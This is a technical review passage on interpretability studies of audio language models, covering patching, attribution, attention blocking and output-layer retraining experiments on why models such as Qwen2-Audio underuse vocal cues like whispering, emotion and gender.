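Fan and colleagues name the Jacobian lens as a more faithful method than the logit lens, although they didn't use it. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains, it first estimates how a small change in the state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final states at the same position and later ones, averaged over many inputs:

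$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix and $N$ is the final normalisation. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the state unchanged.

Fan and colleagues also compared each recording with the model's own caption of it, written without any mention of emotion. On clips where the two versions led to different results, the lens output for the recordings included 39 words for emotional states, such as "frustration" for a sarcastic voice. Only six of these appeared when the model received the caption. Some drop is expected because the captions left out emotion, and a caption can lose details of the words as well as the delivery. Swapping the whispered forecast for the laughing one would be a cleaner test, because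 it would change the style but not the sentence.

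## Interventions inside audio language models

Qwen2-Audio almost never reports that a speaker is whispering, although a probe can decode speaking style from every layer of its language model. Information about the whisper may stay at the audio positions and never reach the position where the model computes its answer. It may also reach that position but have less effect than the text, or be in a form that the output matrix doesn't turn into the right word. Researchers can test these explanations by changing the model's activations or weights.

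### Patching real sound into a silent run

Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, traced how information moves from the sound to the text. They ran each model on a recording and on silence, then repeated the silent run with some activations copied from the real one. If $P$ is the probability of the right answer, the recovery rate is

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{silence}}}{P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{silence}}}$$

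When the probability is 0.9 for the real recording, 0.3 for silence and 0.75 after patching, recovery is 75%. The questions covered gender, language, emotion and animal sounds, and the prompts ended with phrases such as "The speaker's gender is". When Chen and colleagues replaced the states of all text tokens at one layer, the results differed between model families.

| Models | Where recovery rises |
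|---|---|
| Voxtral | Earliest, for attributes such as emotion and gender |
| DeSTA2, DeSTA2.5 | Gradually, levelling off after layer 15 for most attributes |
| Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio | Near zero in early layers, then sharply from about layer 18 |

When text tokens were patched one at a time, the last token had the largest effect in every model. In the middle layers, patching the answer options in the prompt also had an effect for some attributes, such as animal sounds in the Qwen models and language in DeSTA and Voxtral.

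The method guarantees full recovery when the last token's state is patched in the final layer, because that state determines the answer. The layer at which recovery begins is more informative. In the Qwen models, the text states in early layers contain too little information about the sound to restore the answer, so that information must enter the text states from the audio positions in later layers.

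Chen and colleagues suggest saving computation by treating the early layers of audio language models as text-only processors. Their experiment doesn't support this, because it patches only text positions. The early layers also process the vectors at the audio positions, and the later layers may depend on that processing.

Silence removes the whole voice and not only its gender, so it has much the same drawback as the white noise that Glazer and colleagues patched into Whisper. A patch that restored only the information that someone is speaking could therefore raise the probability of the right answer. Patching between recordings of a man and a woman would avoid this problem.

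The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the real recording and incorrectly with silence. The experiment therefore shows how information reaches a correct answer, but not why Qwen2-Audio fails on whispers.

### When the prompt contradicts the recording

A model may also ignore sound because the text contradicts it. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied factual contradictions between speech and text. In one example, a voice says that open stations appear in normal font, the written prompt says that closed stations do, and the model has to choose between "open" and "closed".

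They used attribution patching to find the components that affect such choices. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, while attribution patching estimates all the effects from gradients. Let $a_v$ be the activation of component $v$ with the original statement, $a_v'$ its activation with the opposite statement, and $F$ the difference between the scores of the two answers. The estimated effect is

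$$S(v) = (a_v - a_v') \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{a_v} F(e_k)$$

If a component's activation is a single number that differs by 2, and $F$ rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, the estimate is 0.6. The effect may not be linear, so Cho and colleagues average the gradient over five inputs $e_k$ between the two statements.

Cho and colleagues found that, at the same size, sets of components chosen for sound reproduced the models' performance less well than sets chosen for text. They conclude that the processing of sound is more distributed than the processing of text. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) reports that the processing of sound is concentrated in a few attention heads. Both could be true, since Cho and colleagues counted neurons as well as heads.

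Next, they replaced the activations of the text components with average values. In Qwen2-Audio, this raised the share of answers that followed the sound from 0.33 to 0.82 for contradictory adjectives. They conclude that the text components suppress the sound, but the result would be the same if the text and the sound simply supported different answers. Suppose the text adds 3 to the score for "closed" and the sound adds 2 to the score for "open". Removing the text's contribution changes the answer to "open", even though the text never weakened the sound's contribution. To demonstrate suppression, they would have to show that the sound's contribution shrinks when the text contradicts it.

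Their proposed repair is back-patching. They save the states at the audio positions in a late layer, run the model again, and write those states into an earlier layer. Averaged over eight languages, the share of answers that followed the sound rose from 0.30 to 0.46 in Qwen2-Audio and from 0.41 to 0.48 in Ultravox. They treat 0.5 as a balance between text and sound, but a model that chose at random would also score 0.5. The few results that moved further above 0.5, such as Ultravox's rise from 0.54 to 0.67 on German phrases about time, are better evidence.

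### False claims about a voice

*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) tested the same repair on contradictions about how someone speaks. Its benchmark has 3,594 items about emotion, the speaker's gender and sarcasm. The voice conflicts with a claim in the written prompt, not with the spoken words. For example, a happy recording might come with the prompt "The speaker's emotion is angry", followed by an instruction to listen and a warning that the description may be wrong.

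On average, the models followed the false claim 78% of the time. The table compares this rate with their accuracy without any claim, in per cent. Chance is 12.5% for emotion and 50% for gender.

| Model | Emotion: follows claim | Emotion: correct from sound | Gender: follows claim | Gender: correct from sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 98.7 | 54.1 | 94.9 | 98.7 |
| Audex | 98.7 | 60.9 | 96.4 | 92.0 |
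| DeSTA2.5 | 68.8 | 50.4 | 98.5 | 99.3 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 93.1 | 13.5 | 96.1 | 51.3 |
| SALMONN | 83.9 | 15.0 | 70.7 | 44.7 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 78.3 | 9.9 | 89.1 | 56.1 |

When a model follows a claim, that is evidence of ignoring the sound only if the model can answer from the sound alone. The clearest cases are Qwen2-Audio, Audex and DeSTA2.5 on gender. Phi-4-multimodal passed the study's screening for this ability, but its scores are barely above chance.

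Banerjee and colleagues looked for the mechanism only in Qwen2-Audio. A linear probe identified gender perfectly from encoder layer 13 onwards and after the projector. They conclude that the model does perceive the voice, but they probed only for gender, not emotion. Attribution patching gave the text a contribution of 3.29 and the sound 0.18, a ratio of about 18 to 1. This ratio adds little to what the model's behaviour already showed, since it followed the claim on nearly every item.

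Back-patching had little effect. Before the intervention, the odds of the claimed emotion over the emotion in the voice were about 1,650 to 1. The best setting reduced them to about 690 to 1.

This failure could mean that conflicts about voices have a different mechanism from conflicts about facts. To check whether the repair worked at all in their setup, Banerjee and colleagues rebuilt the factual task with 300 items and tested the repair at the published layers. The share of answers that followed the sound went from 20.7% to 21.3%, with 14 items corrected and 12 made worse. Because the repair also failed on its original task, its failure on voices can't show that the mechanisms differ, and they draw no conclusion about mechanism from it. They used a different synthetic voice, and the published layers may suit only the original recordings.

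The replication compares its gain of 0.7 points with a published gain of 16, but that figure is an average over eight languages. For English, the language the replication tested, Cho and colleagues reported a gain of about 10 points. The two English results still disagree, because the upper end of the replication's 95% interval is 4 points.

Multiplying the vectors at the audio positions by up to 5 didn't help either. Multiplying them by 5 reduced the model's score on a test of basic ability from 100% to 10%. Banerjee and colleagues infer that strengthening the sound is the wrong approach. However, the layers of such language models normalise each vector before computing keys and values, so making a vector longer doesn't directly give it more influence.

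Blocking attention to the false claim worked better. The table shows the results for multiple-choice questions in per cent. "Agreeing items" are those in which the claim matches the voice.

| Positions that can't attend to the claim | Emotion: follows voice | Emotion: agreeing items correct | Gender: follows voice | Gender: agreeing items correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 100.0 | 6.7 | 100.0 |
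| The answer position | 0.0 | 100.0 | 8.3 | 100.0 |
| All positions after the claim | 53.3 | 36.7 | 71.7 | 80.0 |

The claim therefore seems to affect the answer through the question and options between them. According to the abstract, the effect appears only in free-form answers, but the table shows it in multiple choice too, with much worse results for emotion.

In free-form answers, blocking attention in layers 10 to 21 alone cut the share of answers that named the false label from 100% to 38% for emotion and 43% for gender, and accuracy on agreeing items rose. The samples are small, and the interval for emotion runs from 21% to 57%. Without a recording, the same block left accuracy unchanged, so it didn't simply delete the claim. This is good evidence that the text and the sound compete to influence the answer.

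### Replacing the encoder

Models also fail on prompts that contain no false claim, so competition with one can't explain those failures. In *Where Does the Sound Go?*, Jo and colleagues first tested whether the encoder causes them, since training on transcripts may have led Whisper to discard details that a codec preserves. They connected each of five encoders to the same language model, Qwen3.5-4B, and trained a separate projector for each on transcription, sound captions and emotion recognition, keeping the encoders and the language model frozen.

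The table gives average accuracies over 15 classification tasks. The probes use the encoder's own vectors. The last column gives macro-F1 on two separate emotion tests.

| Encoder | Trained to | Probe (%) | Multiple-choice answers (%) | Emotion tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Small | Transcribe | 83.3 | 38.1 | 0.46 |
| Whisper-Tiny | Transcribe | 79.5 | 36.4 | 0.44 |
| EnCodec | Rebuild sound | 62.4 | 28.1 | 0.39 |
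| DAC-VAE | Rebuild sound | 54.7 | 20.8 | 0.40 |
| WavTokenizer | Rebuild sound | 46.3 | 22.9 | 0.36 |

Replacing Whisper with a codec made the answers worse, so preserving more acoustic detail was not enough to improve them. This result doesn't rule out encoders as a cause of errors, because the probe scores suggest that codecs store the relevant properties in a form that is harder to decode, and the study didn't include self-supervised encoders such as WavLM.

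The largest gap was on NSynth, a collection of instrument sounds. With Whisper-Small, the probe identified the instrument family 97% of the time, while the language model chose the right answer 14% of the time. This 83-point gap overstates the failure at the output, because the probe was applied before the projector and the language model. In a later test with a different data split, a probe on the last layer, just before the answer, scored 59.6%. Roughly 37 points of the gap therefore arise by that layer, and about 45 when the model turns that layer's output into an answer.

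### Retraining the answer letters

Jo and colleagues attribute the failure to the output matrix, which has one row of weights for each token. If $h$ is the normalised last-layer state, the score of answer letter $k$ is

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h$$

where $w_k$ is that letter's row. They froze everything else and trained these rows on labelled examples from each task. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy rose by 30 to 42 points, depending on the encoder. They take this as causal evidence that the output matrix is the bottleneck.

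However, the formula is that of a linear probe without its offset, so training the rows to separate the classes amounts to fitting a new probe to the last layer and using it to choose the letter. Jo and colleagues provide figures for comparing the two. The results below are percentage accuracies with Whisper-Small.

| Task | Original | Only offsets trained | Letter rows trained | Last-layer probe |
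|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (IEMOCAP) | 57.9 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 64.3 |
| Spoken digits | 74.5 | 79.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Vocal sounds | 54.0 | 54.0 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| City sounds | 35.2 | 40.2 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| Instruments | 14.7 | 16.7 | 59.7 | 59.6 |
| Music genres | 13.7 | 14.0 | 74.9 | 79.6 |

On five of the six tasks, the retrained output rows match the probe to within half a point, so the intervention adds almost nothing to the probe result. It shows that new output weights could use the information, but not that the original weights were meant to express it. If the last layer contained information about which microphone made a recording, the same training would produce weights that match answer letters to microphones, but nobody would conclude that the original model had failed to report something it was meant to express.

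Training only offsets, each of which makes one letter more likely for every recording, produced small gains, so a general preference for certain letters explains little of the failure. Restricting the model to answer letters raised accuracy by an average of only 0.23 points, which rules out most formatting errors as the cause.

The model may never have learned to connect some of these sounds with their names. Of the six tasks, only the emotion task came from a dataset in the training mixture, and retraining the rows helped it least. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a similar gap in the text model Pythia, whose hidden states distinguish singular from plural subjects early in training, before its output does.

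When asked to answer in words instead of letters, the original model scored 99.0% on spoken digits, so it could already name the digits and had trouble only converting them into letters. It scored 12.1% on instruments, no better than with letters, so it had trouble naming the instruments.

Jo and colleagues also trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) throughout the language model. The adapters gave limited and uneven gains, which the researchers take as further evidence that the problem lies at the output. The comparison is unfair, because they trained the adapters on the general training mixture but the letter rows on labels for the tested tasks.

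### Directions that the answer doesn't depend on

Exchanging decodable information between two recordings directly tests whether a model uses it. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, did this for emotion in five models. They first measured how much of the decodable emotion information reaches the scores of the four answer options. The table shows percentage accuracies on CREMA-D, the collection of acted emotional speech.

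| Model | Model's answers | Best linear rule on the option scores | Probe on the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 90.6 | 94.3 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3 | 90.0 | 95.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7 | 73.3 | 87.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 39.9 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 27.9 | 35.4 | 72.2 |

In Qwen2-Audio, a better rule for comparing the option scores would close most of the accuracy gap between the model's answers and the probe. Correcting for each model's average preference for each option, without using any labels, raised accuracy by 1 to 14 points in all ten combinations of model and dataset. In Phi-4-multimodal, no linear rule on the option scores comes close to the probe's accuracy, so most of the decodable information lies in directions that don't affect those scores.

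They paired recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions. They then replaced one recording's state along four chosen directions with the other's, and compared the effect with that of the same replacement along four random directions. Using the directions of the option words in the output matrix changed the answer up to 36 percentage points more often than using random directions. For the directions that best decoded emotion outside the space spanned by the option words, the difference was at most about 2 points.

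This is better evidence than a probe gives that a model does not use information it encodes, although emotion could affect the answer through more than four directions. In Qwen2-Audio, the effect of the outside directions also depended on the layer. It was largest at layer 20, where these directions moved answers towards the other recording's emotion as often as the option directions did, and weaker closer to the output.

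Pushing a model's internal state towards an emotion is a weaker test. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged added the average difference between angry and neutral states to a late layer of Qwen2.5-Omni. The model then labelled 100% of angry clips as angry, up from 37%, but a large enough push also made models mislabel clips from the other class. The added vector is the same for every clip, so it biases the answer without making it depend more on the voice.

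### Training earlier layers

If the output matrix were the main problem, changes near the output should help most. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) trained LoRA adapters in different layers of two models, using about 104,000 labelled questions. Some questions were about the whole recording, such as the speaker's emotion, and others were about patterns within it, such as which word is stressed. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

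| Model | Layers trained | Whole recording | Patterns within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0–15 | 20.3 | 16.3 |
| | 10–25 | 18.9 | 30.8 |
| | 32–47 | 8.2 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2–11 | 12.8 | 44.4 |
| | 12–21 | 9.9 | 30.1 |
| | 18–27 | 7.8 | 19.2 |

Changing earlier layers gave larger gains than changing the last ones. In Gemma, adapters trained in layers 10 to 25 kept 76% of their gain on whole-recording questions when active only at the audio positions, and 22% when active only at the text positions. For patterns within a recording, Qwen2.5-Omni needed changes at both audio and text positions. These results count against an explanation based only on the output matrix, and against treating early layers as text-only processors.

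These results don't prove that the fault lies in the early layers. An adapter there can change what every later layer receives, so it may be the best place to correct a fault that arises elsewhere. The labelled questions also taught the models the tasks. Peng and colleagues partly address this by training another version of Gemma without any questions about gender or word stress. It still improved on both, although related questions about age or word timing may have helped.

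Models also differ in where they lose a cue. In Gemma, a probe identified which of two passages had the higher pitch 97.9% of the time at layer 4, but its accuracy fell through layers 10 to 25, and the model's answers were at chance. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a probe still identified a lengthened word 96.2% of the time at the last layer, while the model answered correctly only 37.1% of the time. The probes were given the start and end of each passage or word, which the models were not, so these gaps overstate how much usable information the models failed to use.

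The explanations therefore apply to different failures. A false claim in the prompt can outweigh a voice that the model would otherwise classify correctly. Information about an instrument's sound can reach the last layer even if the model hasn't learned to connect it to the instrument's name. Information about a difference in pitch can fade before the last layer. For the whispered clips, blocking attention to the spoken words would show whether they compete with the voice. Swapping states between whispered and ordinary recordings of the same sentence would show at which layer, if any, the whisper affects Qwen2-Audio's answer.
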